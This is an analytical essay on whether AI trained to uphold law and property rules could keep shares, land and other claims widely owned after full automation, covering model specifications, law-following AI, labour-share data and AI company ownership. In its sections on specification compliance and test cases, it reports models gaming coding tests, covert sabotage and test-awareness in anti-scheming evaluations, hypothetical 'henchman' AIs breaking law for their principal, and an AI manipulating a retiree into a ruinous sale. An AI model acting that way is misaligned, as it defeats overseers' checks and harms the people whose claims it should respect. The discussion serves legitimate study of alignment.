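# Whether AI aligned to law and property could keep resources widely, but not universally, owned after automation

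## Resource claims when human work no longer pays

Under full automation, machines do every paid task for less than a person needs to live on, so human work earns almost nothing. People would then live on what they own, what the law grants them, or what others choose to give them. One hope is that developers would train AI systems to uphold a body of law or a set of property rules, and that those rules would keep shares, land and other assets in many hands, though not in everyone's. This would not require writing a complete moral ideal into a machine or agreeing on an equal split. However, some people would own nothing, and everyone else would depend on entitlements they could no longer back with their own work.

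The definition requires more than machines that outperform people at every job. Under comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the stronger party still gains by concentrating on the work where its advantage is greatest. People might therefore still find buyers for their work, but not necessarily at a wage they can live on. A commenter on *In Defense of Technological Unemployment as the Main AI Concern*, a LessWrong post, points out that nothing in economics guarantees a wage above subsistence: if an android costs a penny and works ten times as well as a person, no employer will pay the person enough to eat. A reply argues that someone with land could put the android to work on it and live off the result, but this only helps people who have land.

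### What people without assets rely on now

In an economy that still needs human work, people with no savings can earn money by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts labour's share of US output at around 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending at around 70% of output. Ordinary people get most of their money from the firms that employ them, and firms make what ordinary people want because those people have money to spend.

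In a US Bureau of Labor Statistics series, the labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. It continued to fall in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9% in the business-sector series on FRED's *Business Sector* (2026) page. The decline is milder elsewhere. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* reports that the labour share was lower in 2025 than in 2015 in most regions, but higher in Central and Southern Asia. All these labour shares are far above the level expected under full automation, when labour's share would approach zero and the capital share, the fraction of all income that goes to owners of assets, would approach one.

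Taxes on wages also help fund the state, and most EU countries tax labour at a higher rate than capital. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) estimate how public finances change when income shifts from labour to capital. If labour's share of income is s, and the tax rates on labour and capital are a and b, the two taxes raise a × s + b × (1 − s) as a share of total income. Each percentage point of income that shifts from workers to owners therefore lowers revenue by a − b percentage points of total income. In their main scenario for the EU, machines take over a further 5 percentage points of tasks in private firms and 2.5 in public services. The economy grows by 12%, but the deficit still widens by nearly one percentage point of value added if public services keep up with demand.

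Full automation lies far outside that model, but the tax formula still applies. With made-up rates of 40% on labour and 20% on capital, the two taxes raise 32% of income when labour's share is 0.6 and 20% when it is zero. A government could close the gap by taxing capital at 32%, and all of the revenue would then come from capital owners.

Work gives people bargaining power as well as an income. Workers can strike, and states need people to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed rulers to extend schooling and political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Under full automation, people would have no work to withhold, so a strike would cost employers nothing. Automated forces need not have the family ties to protesters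 that can make human police hesitate. A government funded by AI profits would also have less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. Elections might continue as before, but people would have lost much of the leverage that supports them.

The usual evidence for this comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other rents instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026) draws the parallel with AI and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so. It exaggerates when it says that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies better support a narrower claim, that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable and still give them little say. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly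 benefits most of its people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so it is a fair test of whether good institutions can survive that kind of income. But it is one small country, and its citizens still work and pay taxes.

### Claims, title and control

Without wages, people would need resource claims, which are enforceable entitlements to use a resource, receive income from it or direct it. Examples include company shares, land titles and statutory rights to a yearly dividend from a public fund. The prospect of a gift is not a resource claim, because the hoped-for recipient cannot enforce it. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander reassures anxious Silicon Valley readers, partly in jest, that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander says that even if a few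 oligarchs end up with everything, the readers' worst case is therefore a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Even if he is right, the readers would have no legal right to the moon.

Welfare payments fall between the two. The recipient can legally enforce the payment, but only until the legislature repeals it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government that hands out the proceeds of AI would gain leverage over its citizens just as they lose leverage over it. Ownership is appealing partly because owners don't have to ask for the money every year.

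Ownership combines legal title, income and control, but different people can hold each of these. Legal title is the law's record of who owns a resource. Income is the money or goods that actually reach a person. Control is the actual power to decide what happens to the resource. In a large company, a shareholder has title to some of the shares, collects a dividend when the board declares one, and has a few votes among millions. A pensioner whose fund holds the same shares gets income without title, because the fund's trustees own the shares and cast the votes. The chief executive may own almost none of the company and still decide which factories open, whom the firm hires and, at an AI developer, what goes into training the models.

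Legal title and actual control normally stay roughly in line because people do as the law directs. Shareholders elect the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. If the chief executive refuses to leave, the bank stops honouring their signature and eventually a bailiff comes. *On Owning Galaxies*, a forum post of January 2026, asks whether a chief executive whose AI obeys only them would step down because the board pointed to its legal right. After full automation the bank clerk and the bailiff are AIs too, so the board's right has effect only if those AIs act on it. Shareholders and pensioners are even more exposed, because they could keep every title they have and still lose both the income and any control.

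### How widely people hold claims

Resource claims are concentrated when a small group holds nearly all of them. They are universally held when every person has some, though not necessarily the same amount. They are widely but not universally held when a large part of the population has some and other people have none.

Economists usually measure inequality in claims with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. They rank people from poorest to richest and plot the share of all claims held by the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal with an area of one half beneath it. Inequality makes the curve sag below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is the area between the two, divided by one half.

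If a fraction p of people hold equal claims and the rest hold none, the Lorenz curve stays at zero across the people without claims, then rises in a straight line to the top corner. The region under the curve is a triangle with width p, height 1 and area p/2. The Gini coefficient is therefore (1/2 − p/2) ÷ 1/2, which simplifies to 1 − p. If 60% of people hold claims, the coefficient is 0.4.

The Gini coefficient is not enough by itself, because it does not show how many people own nothing. If 100 people share 100 units, the coefficient is 0.4 when 60 people have about 1.67 units each and 40 have nothing. It is also 0.4 when the poorer half have 0.2 units each and the richer half have 1.8. If the economy then grows tenfold while everyone's fraction of it stays fixed, each member of the poorer half has 2 units, which is more than each member of the richer half had before. In the first distribution,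 the 40 people without claims still have nothing. While people can earn wages, a job can relieve the hardship of having no assets, but under full automation people without assets have to live on gifts.

In the more realistic case where holders own unequal amounts, the coefficient for the whole population is 1 − p(1 − g), where g is the coefficient among holders. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022, and that the coefficient for holdings of public shares is well over 0.9. If the other 58% had held equal amounts, it would have been 0.42. The formula therefore implies a coefficient above 0.8 among shareholders alone. Americans already own shares widely but not universally, although the value of those shares is extremely concentrated.

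Whether ownership counts as wide also depends on which population is counted. A commenter on *In Defense of Technological Unemployment* says the poorest 55% of the world's people own about 1% of its capital. Ownership could be wide within one rich country while most of humanity owns almost nothing.

### Five conditions

For AI aligned to law and property to keep claims in many hands, all of the following have to be true:

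1. Developers can align AIs to the structure, which means training them to uphold a set of laws or ownership rules, as opposed to one person's wishes or a moral ideal.
2. Many people hold claims when full automation arrives.
3. The claims stay in many hands while people lawfully buy, sell, save, borrow and inherit.
4. The AIs do not overturn the structure.
5. The people who control the AIs do not overturn it either.

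Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. AIs that enforce property law perfectly will protect a concentrated distribution just as well as a wide one. People who start with equal shares may legally sell them to pay a debt or because a persuasive AI advised it. An AI trained to uphold the rules may not keep upholding them once nobody can stop it from breaking them. And a law-abiding AI does little to protect owners if whoever controls the legislature legalizes expropriation, the taking of people's claims without consent or fair payment.

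If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. They are not independent, and some of the links between them make it more likely that all five hold. An AI genuinely committed to the law would be unlikely to seize property for itself, and might refuse its owner's order to seize it. Even if all five conditions held, they would do nothing for people who started with no claims.

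### Where the question came from

The hope that property law could support people once their work no longer pays long predates current AI. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly that the locals are law-abiding enough to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves, Hanson thought, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable if not central place in their world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, modest savings now and secure property later could keep many descendants alive. An early response, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, offers some support for this view, since the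 strong may hesitate to loot one minority for fear of belonging to the next.

*In Defense of Technological Unemployment* mentions Hanson's suggestion and calls it "really dubious" whether people would be able to keep the wealth. Readers' comments anticipate most of the chain above. One reader notes that property rights would require aligned AIs in law enforcement. Another observes that a small group owns a disproportionate part of the leading AI companies and has little reason to give up power. A third expects AIs to gradually acquire property through ordinary dealings, since people gain by handing assets to more efficient managers and AIs gain little by handing them back. There is also a flat assertion that superhuman AIs will not obey property rights, and the reason given is that taking things is much easier than buying them for anyone with a huge strategic advantage.

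One commenter in that thread objects to settling for wide ownership, arguing that anyone with enough control to make an AI obey property law could probably also make it obey a law that gives poor people public assistance. This seems right as far as the engineering goes. It suggests that if some people end up with no claims, the reason will be who writes the law, much more than what an AI can learn to uphold.

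The dispute then reached a wider audience. On 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued that under full automation the wealthiest would come to own nearly everything unless governments taxed capital heavily. *On Owning Galaxies* replied in January that property rights depend on power and would not survive superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at practically every task. In a comment on that post, Alexander replied that an AI might follow its model specification, the developer's document on how it should behave, in which case money could remain valuable.

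## What it means to align an AI to a legal structure

The first of the five conditions is that developers can train AIs to uphold a set of laws or ownership rules. Suppose the chief executive of a large company tells its AI to issue a block of new shares to a friend, which would shrink everyone else's stake, without the shareholder vote that company law requires. Whether the AI complies depends on what its developers aligned it to.

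An AI aligned to the chief executive's intent issues the shares. One aligned to the shareholders' collective intent finds out what they want, presumably by counting votes, and refuses if most of them object. But it would also help a majority squeeze out the small shareholders if the majority voted to do so. An AI aligned to a moral ideal would work out which outcome is best, and might conclude that neither the friend nor the shareholders should have the shares while other people have nothing. An AI aligned to the law refuses until the company holds a valid vote, then issues the shares even if the result is unfair.

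A small shareholder has good reason to prefer an AI aligned to law, because under the other targets their claim depends on somebody's goodwill or on a moral theory. Collective intent also needs law to settle who counts as a shareholder and what counts as a vote, and it doesn't protect people outside the company. One reader of *On Owning Galaxies* asks whether a company could align its AI to its own interests and ruin the rest of the world, which seems easier than a chief executive doing it alone.

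Robin Hanson gives a similar reason for preferring law to shared values. People have never agreed on values, but they can live together because they share a law that keeps the peace and lets them trade. On this view, people could tolerate AIs with quite strange values as long as those AIs kept to a law that both sides could accept. Hanson expected the AIs to have their own reasons for obeying the law, whereas the proposals below try to train them to obey it.

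Aligning an AI to law instead of morality does not make the engineering easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks the hard part is getting a powerful AI to do even a narrow task safely, rather than teaching it morality. For example, he thinks nobody knows how to get one to make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells without destroying the world as a side effect. If he is right, nobody knows how to make a superintelligence respect land titles either.

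### How a document shapes a model

Developers first train a model to predict text across an enormous collection of writing, which teaches it a lot about law and how people break it. Then they train its behaviour. Suppose a user asks for help backdating a deed to keep a house out of a divorce settlement. The model produces several answers, and a human grader, or another AI that has the relevant passage of the model specification, scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers repeat this over a huge range of requests. In a variant called deliberative alignment, they also teach the model the text of the rules and train it to reason through them before answering.

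The model therefore learns the specification largely through graded examples. It does not look up the document as a judge looks up a statute, unless someone includes the text in its input. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read and debate.

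The same post gives four reasons why OpenAI's models depart from the Spec:

- Training can lag behind a new version.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec.
- No training process covers every situation.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

The last of these matters most for property. A model might refuse to forge deeds because it has learned to respect title or just that graders dislike forgery. These two motives would lead to different answers only when nobody was grading.

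### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The Spec is now based on five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first value the foundation. The Spec mostly aligns AI to human intent, with law as one of the limits.

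The October 2025 Model Spec sets the limits through a chain of command that ranks instructions in five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules are at the top. They come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. A model should follow a user's instruction unless it conflicts with one at a higher level.

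*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged. But OpenAI's description of the purpose of root rules now puts more weight on preventing "violating applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz dislikes the change, though it is mildly good news for anyone hoping that AIs will uphold property law. A new note also bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.

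An AI can obey the law without enforcing it. In September 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec headed "No other objectives", under which the model should not take it upon itself to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing. This rule seems compatible with AI protecting people's shares, although a critic of the property argument sees a contradiction, because an AI could enforce the law on a court's order, as a human bailiff does. The rule does exclude an AI that notices its owner robbing a pension fund and intervenes uninvited.

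OpenAI's red lines on concentrations of power are unchanged from 2025. The company will not allow anyone to use its models for mass surveillance, persecution, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes", and it wants humanity to control how people use AI. None mentions ownership. The red lines appear in the Spec's overview, which OpenAI addresses mainly to human readers, so they are closer to a public promise than to an instruction to the model. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

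Anthropic relies more on judgement than OpenAI does, and its target for Claude, its AI model, is a mixture of law and moral ideals. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the gap has widened. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic treats the rule of law as one of many values Claude should weigh. It is much firmer that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the powerful remain accountable, and whether they act openly. Anthropic also warns that the law may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, or may change in ways that make them more likely. In such cases Claude should consider the purpose of checks and balances as well as what the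 law requires.

### Law-following AI

Neither company has made law the main target of alignment. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that it should be for some uses. They imagine AI agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. They also assume that each agent is loyal, meaning that it consistently acts for the benefit of its principal, the person giving the instructions. This assumption doesn't settle what a loyal agent does when its principal would gain from a crime.

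One possibility is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves its principal. It avoids most crimes, because fines and lawsuits would hurt its principal, but it breaks the law whenever its principal would gain overall. A law-following AI refuses to break the law even when its principal would gain. The two behave the same where the authorities reliably catch lawbreakers, but differently where enforcement is weak. The distinction is therefore vital after full automation, when the police, the auditors and the bank are AIs too. If they are all henchmen of the same principal, nobody is left to enforce the law against that principal.

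Lawyers have mostly tried to control software by holding its owner liable. O'Keefe and colleagues do not object to this, but they point out that immunity doctrines often shield governments and officials from such suits. They would place duties directly on the AI, making it a "legal actor" that has duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical assessment of the proposal, finds some precedent in Spain's legal category of entities without legal personality. To enforce the duties, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest penalties for people who build or use henchmen. They would also require anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting, especially government, to show first that it follows the law.

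They want AI to obey a core set of laws, made up of central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass), but they do not demand perfect obedience to every law. *Law-Following AI 1*, the 2022 post in which O'Keefe introduced the idea, likewise refers to some defined set of human-made rules.

An AI that followed the core laws O'Keefe and colleagues are confident about would not steal a house or defraud the homeowner. But most of a property structure is outside that core, in company law, trust law, inheritance, land registration and the rules on who gets paid first in a bankruptcy. An AI could obey every core law and still help a board deny dividends to small shareholders. Anyone relying on law-following AI to keep ownership wide would need a much longer list of laws.

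**Unclear law.** Earlier proposals mostly assumed that programmers would translate a few rules into code, which works badly for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language with some reliability. Their law-following agent would search for the rules that apply, check whether they have changed, reason about the case and ask a lawyer about hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk the agent may take, but they would sometimes let it take an action that it judges may be illegal.

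OpenAI's 2025 Spec handled conflicts between its root rules more simply, by having the model do nothing. This is sensible for a chatbot but works badly for a land registry. If two cousins claim the same farm and the AI registrar does nothing, the cousin already living there keeps it.

Law can settle conflicts between people's preferences, which are inevitable over property. If I want your field and you want to keep it, law at least gives an answer that neither of us chose. A commenter on O'Keefe's 2022 post doubts that law adds anything, because an AI that follows human preferences will keep obviously good rules anyway. On this view, developers might as well encode what people want. This is a decent argument for a rule against murder, but it is weaker where preferences conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues add that in a democracy the law's answer has a legitimacy that a developer's own values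 lack. That argument does not carry over to dictatorships, and an AI that works across borders still needs a way to determine which country's law applies.

### Alexander's argument from specifications

Scott Alexander's argument in the comments on *On Owning Galaxies* doesn't depend on any new legal doctrine. He offers it as one scenario among many, and accepts that nobody gets anything if AI turns out misaligned.

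1. Insofar as current AIs are aligned, they are aligned to a specification, in the spirit in which the company meant it.
2. Future specifications will probably resemble today's: serve your users well, don't break national law, don't embarrass the company, and defer to some kind of corporate board, perhaps with government members, that can change the rules.
3. These are the instructions one would give a good remote worker, and developers will have little time to replace them between AIs that work like remote workers and superintelligence.
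4. Insiders would find it hard to swap in a different specification unnoticed.
5. Policymakers will ask the resulting superintelligences for advice, and a new economy will grow out of the old one, with money still worth something.

In this scenario, ownership survives because no one with authority over the AIs acts to abolish it, and because many of the people with authority are rich, not because anyone decides that shareholders deserve galaxies. Alexander thinks it is possible to align AI to a moral good that would redistribute everything, but that it is very hard and companies have no reason to try.

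I find the second step more convincing than the third. OpenAI revised its Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026) and the October announcement, and kept the chain of command each time. The changes covered topics such as teenagers' safety, mental health and the side effects of an agent's actions. This is as we would expect if companies keep amending the same document instead of starting again, but the evidence comes from a period when nobody had a superintelligence to instruct.

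### Models still break their specifications

The first reply to Alexander was that AIs plainly do not follow their specifications now. They cheat on programming tasks, for instance by gaming the test that checks their code. The critic takes this as a sign that models have not absorbed the training and will not apply it in new situations. Alexander concedes that current models are not fully aligned in this way, but replies that no known method generalizes fully. He argues that if people survive superintelligence, someone will have found a method that does, and it could as easily be this one. Another commenter argues that models mostly follow the specification but learn to make an exception for coding tests because training rewards them for cheating. If so, rewarding an AI for making money could teach it a similar exception.

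*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published guidelines. It generated prompts aimed at each statement, had the developers' own models judge the answers, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The test is lenient, because a judge from the same developer may share the tested model's blind spots.

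Training an AI on explicit rules can greatly reduce how often it breaks them. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason from a short specification that forbade covert action, such as secretly sabotaging a task or hiding information from users. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, o3 often noticed in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and it misbehaved less when it noticed, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the tests.

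OpenAI released its own evaluation suite, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models comply more, and attributes most of the gain to broad, real improvement and a small part to judging older models by newer rules. But it repeated in the October 2026 Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts this caveat at the start of a guide for businesses.

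All three tests measure obedience to a company's rules. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want a tougher test for AI agents in government, one that proves they obey the law even when their superiors tell them not to. Such a test needs cases where the legal answer is clear, the order is illegal and the agent does not realize it is being tested. The last requirement is getting harder to meet as models improve. A failure rate of 0.4% would be excellent for an assistant but alarming in an AI that handles a million property transfers a day, because 4,000 of them would go wrong.

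### Rules for assistants, and rules that conflict

A second group of critics doubts that the documents would suit a superintelligence even if models followed them perfectly. One commenter describes the Spec as a text about how to avoid being misused, by refusing harmful requests and being honest with the user. It offers much less guidance for an AI that runs an economy and meets situations no user ever described. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since the company usually writes the Spec for models zero to three months ahead of the present. The October 2026 version goes further, adding a section under which the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and flag any sign that oversight has failed. But a model that has learned to recognize a rule in conversations may not keep it when breaking it would win control of the world.

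Zvi Mowshowitz raised similar doubts about the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. He describes the spec as a five-level chain of command with one set of rules for safety and another for performance, and questions whether following rules in this way will keep working as AIs become more capable.

The third complaint is that the rules conflict. A chain of command settles conflicts between levels but does little to settle conflicts within a level. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate principles and gave them to twelve leading models. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and in these cases the specifications tended to be contradictory or vague.

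Law also has plenty of contradictions, but courts hear both sides and give rulings that bind later cases. OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution that needs case law around it, and uses worked examples and revisions as that case law. The company therefore acts as author, legislature and judge. Aligning an AI to actual law would give the last two jobs to institutions outside the company, which seems to me the best argument for doing it.

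### Three test cases

Suppose a board follows every procedure in dismissing the executive who trained its AI, but the executive still has the passwords and tells the AI to ignore the dismissal. An AI aligned to the executive's intent would obey. A law-following AI should treat the passwords only as evidence of authority and accept the board's decision.

The AI first has to establish that the board's decision to dismiss the executive is valid. The executive will say that the meeting lacked a quorum or that two directors had a conflict of interest, and may be right. The AI then needs a court to rule on the dispute, and a rule for whom to obey until the court decides. Current specifications give limited help. OpenAI's Spec lets only OpenAI issue system-level instructions, but in a boardroom fight, company law determines who can act for OpenAI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025)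 describes a governing board as the most obvious arrangement for a superintelligence project. The board would have ultimate authority, including when the AI's constitution is unclear or needs changing. This would settle the dismissal, but it would also leave the board free to rewrite the constitution unless the AI put the law above the board.

Until now, human staff have decided such contests. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. A fully automated company has no employees who could threaten to leave, so the AI's reading of the law could decide the matter by itself.

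A legislature might cancel one group's claims, for example by passing a statute that voids all shares held by people who live abroad. This is the case in which an AI that follows the law is most dangerous to owners. The AI can check whether the constitution requires compensation or equal treatment, and it can wait for the courts to rule. But if the courts uphold the statute, or the legislature lawfully amends the constitution, the AI will carry out the cancellation more thoroughly than any human civil service could.

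Developers could tell the AI to refuse to follow laws that are legal but illegitimate, as Anthropic's warning about bad laws roughly implies. But this would give the AI a veto over elected governments. An AI that blocks the seizure of foreigners' shares might also block a wealth tax or a land reform that would have given claims to people who had none. A legislature could instead put property rules beyond amendment, but that would make any mistakes in them permanent. By contrast, Forethought suggests that major new laws should expire unless renewed. If a property law expired after 20 years, though, owners with no wages could count on their property only until then.

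The AIs might also elect the legislature. One commenter on the older LessWrong thread about technological unemployment predicts that if AIs became citizens, they would soon form a majority, win every office and pass a 100% wealth tax without breaking any law. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this route by arguing for legal duties but not for legal personhood, though their proposal would not prevent a later legislature from granting AIs the vote.

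**An AI talks an owner into a ruinous contract.** A fund's AI might persuade a retired nurse to swap shares that pay all her bills for a lump sum that will run out in six years. It could do this without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention and approaching her when she is likely to be lonely. Courts can set aside contracts for fraud, duress or undue influence, but those doctrines developed around human salespeople, and courts will usually hold an adult to terms she understood. A law-following AI would then enforce the contract and transfer the shares.

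The specifications do better than the law in this case, up to a point. OpenAI rules out manipulation, and under its value of care the model should consider the circumstances of everyone its work affects. But the AI's user is the fund, not the nurse. If she has an AI of her own, Mowshowitz's reading of the new Spec suggests that it would warn her she was making a mistake but let her make it, out of respect for her choices. If the AIs of millions of owners did the same, most of a country's shares could move into a few funds through legally valid transfers.

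Legislators could require a cooling-off period or independent advice before anyone sells the last of their income. They could also make some claims inalienable, so that any contract to sell them would be invalid and a law-following AI would refuse to carry it out. The nurse would then keep her income, but she couldn't sell it even when selling was wise.

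## Claims held through company shares

The nurse in the last case had shares to sell, but whether most people would have any depends on how they get their claims. Distributing claims through the stock market would require the least change to current law. People would own the companies that own the machines, either by buying shares themselves or through a pension fund that buys for them. After full automation, profits would reach people as dividends or as cash from selling a few shares at a time.

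Suppose a household owns $50,000 of shares and can draw 4% a year, or $2,000, without running them down. To live on $30,000 a year at today's prices, it would need the shares to become 15 times as valuable. Full automation might bring that much growth, so a small holding could be enough to live on.

### Who owns shares now

The 58% of Americans who held shares in 2022 include everyone whose retirement account is partly in the stock market. Only about a fifth of families owned shares directly, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Most of the value belongs to far fewer people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) writes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the top 1% own 54% of US public equities and about 35% of all wealth. The top 10% own around nine-tenths of the equities, according to Federal Reserve data.

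This leaves roughly a tenth of the shares for the 48% of families who own some but are outside the top 10%. Their average holding is about a fifth of the national average (0.10 ÷ 0.48). If income were ten times today's and followed shareholdings exactly, these families would average about twice today's mean income, and the other 42% would get nothing. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.84 if holdings were equal within each of these groups. The real figure is higher because holdings within the groups are unequal.

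Global figures are rougher. Bostrom cites a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for wealth and guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for shares, since financial assets are more concentrated than wealth in general. The guess looks low, because the coefficient for the United States alone is well over 0.9 and people in most other countries own fewer shares than Americans do. It also can't be used to work out how many people own shares. The coefficient equals 1 − p(1 − g), where p is the fraction of people who own shares and g is the coefficient among those owners. It is therefore at least 1 − p, so a value of 0.92 means only that at least 8% of people own shares.

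### Who owns the AI developers

A pension fund shares in AI profits only if it owns shares in the companies that earn them. As of December 2026, the public can buy shares in most of the leading American developers but not in OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta listed long ago, though small groups hold the controlling stakes in both. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $75 billion when it went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It had pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

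Anthropic followed on 19 November with its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). At that price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion.

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion, but said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In September, Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The company's president, Greg Brockman, now expects it to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation took about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, though later fundraising diluted both stakes. Microsoft's shareholders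 already indirectly own a small part of OpenAI.

Anthropic's public offering came to about 8% of the company. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and that Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6% by converting all its notes. The 8% estimate uses a total of a little over 13 billion shares, calculated from Amazon's 1.94 billion. The seven co-founders plan to donate 80% of their equity, a pledge that *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Inquisitr, 2026) values at $112 billion. Their whole holding is therefore worth about $140 billion, slightly less than Amazon's.

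Most of that 8% went to institutions. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering, less than 2% of the company, for retail investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds and 401(k) plans, the usual American workplace pensions, to buy the stock over time, which would make more people part-owners without their choosing it.

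Control is narrower still. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Right to profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where law requires |
| F | A company organized by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
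| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Even if everyone who bought Anthropic shares on the market voted together, they could not outvote the co-founders or choose most of the directors. This is deliberate, as the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company so that they can put its public mission ahead of shareholders' returns. Public investors have to trust the trustees and the founders, however many people own shares.

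### Bostrom's proposal

In June 2025, before SpaceX and Anthropic had listed, Bostrom argued that governments should build on this arrangement instead of replacing it. His proposal is for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly an AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. The Open Global Investment model has five elements:

1. One or more companies develop AGI and encourage people and institutions around the world to buy their shares.
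2. The companies and governments reduce the risk of expropriation.
3. The companies adopt stronger corporate governance than usual.
4. They operate under a government's rules for responsible AI, or in partnership with the government.
5. Governments add international agreements and other measures as far as these are desirable and feasible.

His worked example is AGI Corp, a single American company that sells shares to spread its initial ownership widely. Anyone in the world can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and Class C shares carry a thousand. AGI Corp might sell these two classes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or allot Class C shares to its founders. Rival powers may also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% of the company for any one country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity hold a significant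 part of the company. The board meets more often than most and has its own resources for checking on management.

The US government can still ban an unsafe product or stop AGI Corp from developing more advanced AI. In return, it promises not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. It might also help AGI Corp by holding back its competitors, but Bostrom's model also works with several companies, and he doesn't choose between the two versions. He thinks the present situation roughly approximates his model, so much of his practical advice is to resist plans, such as nationalization, that would move further from it.

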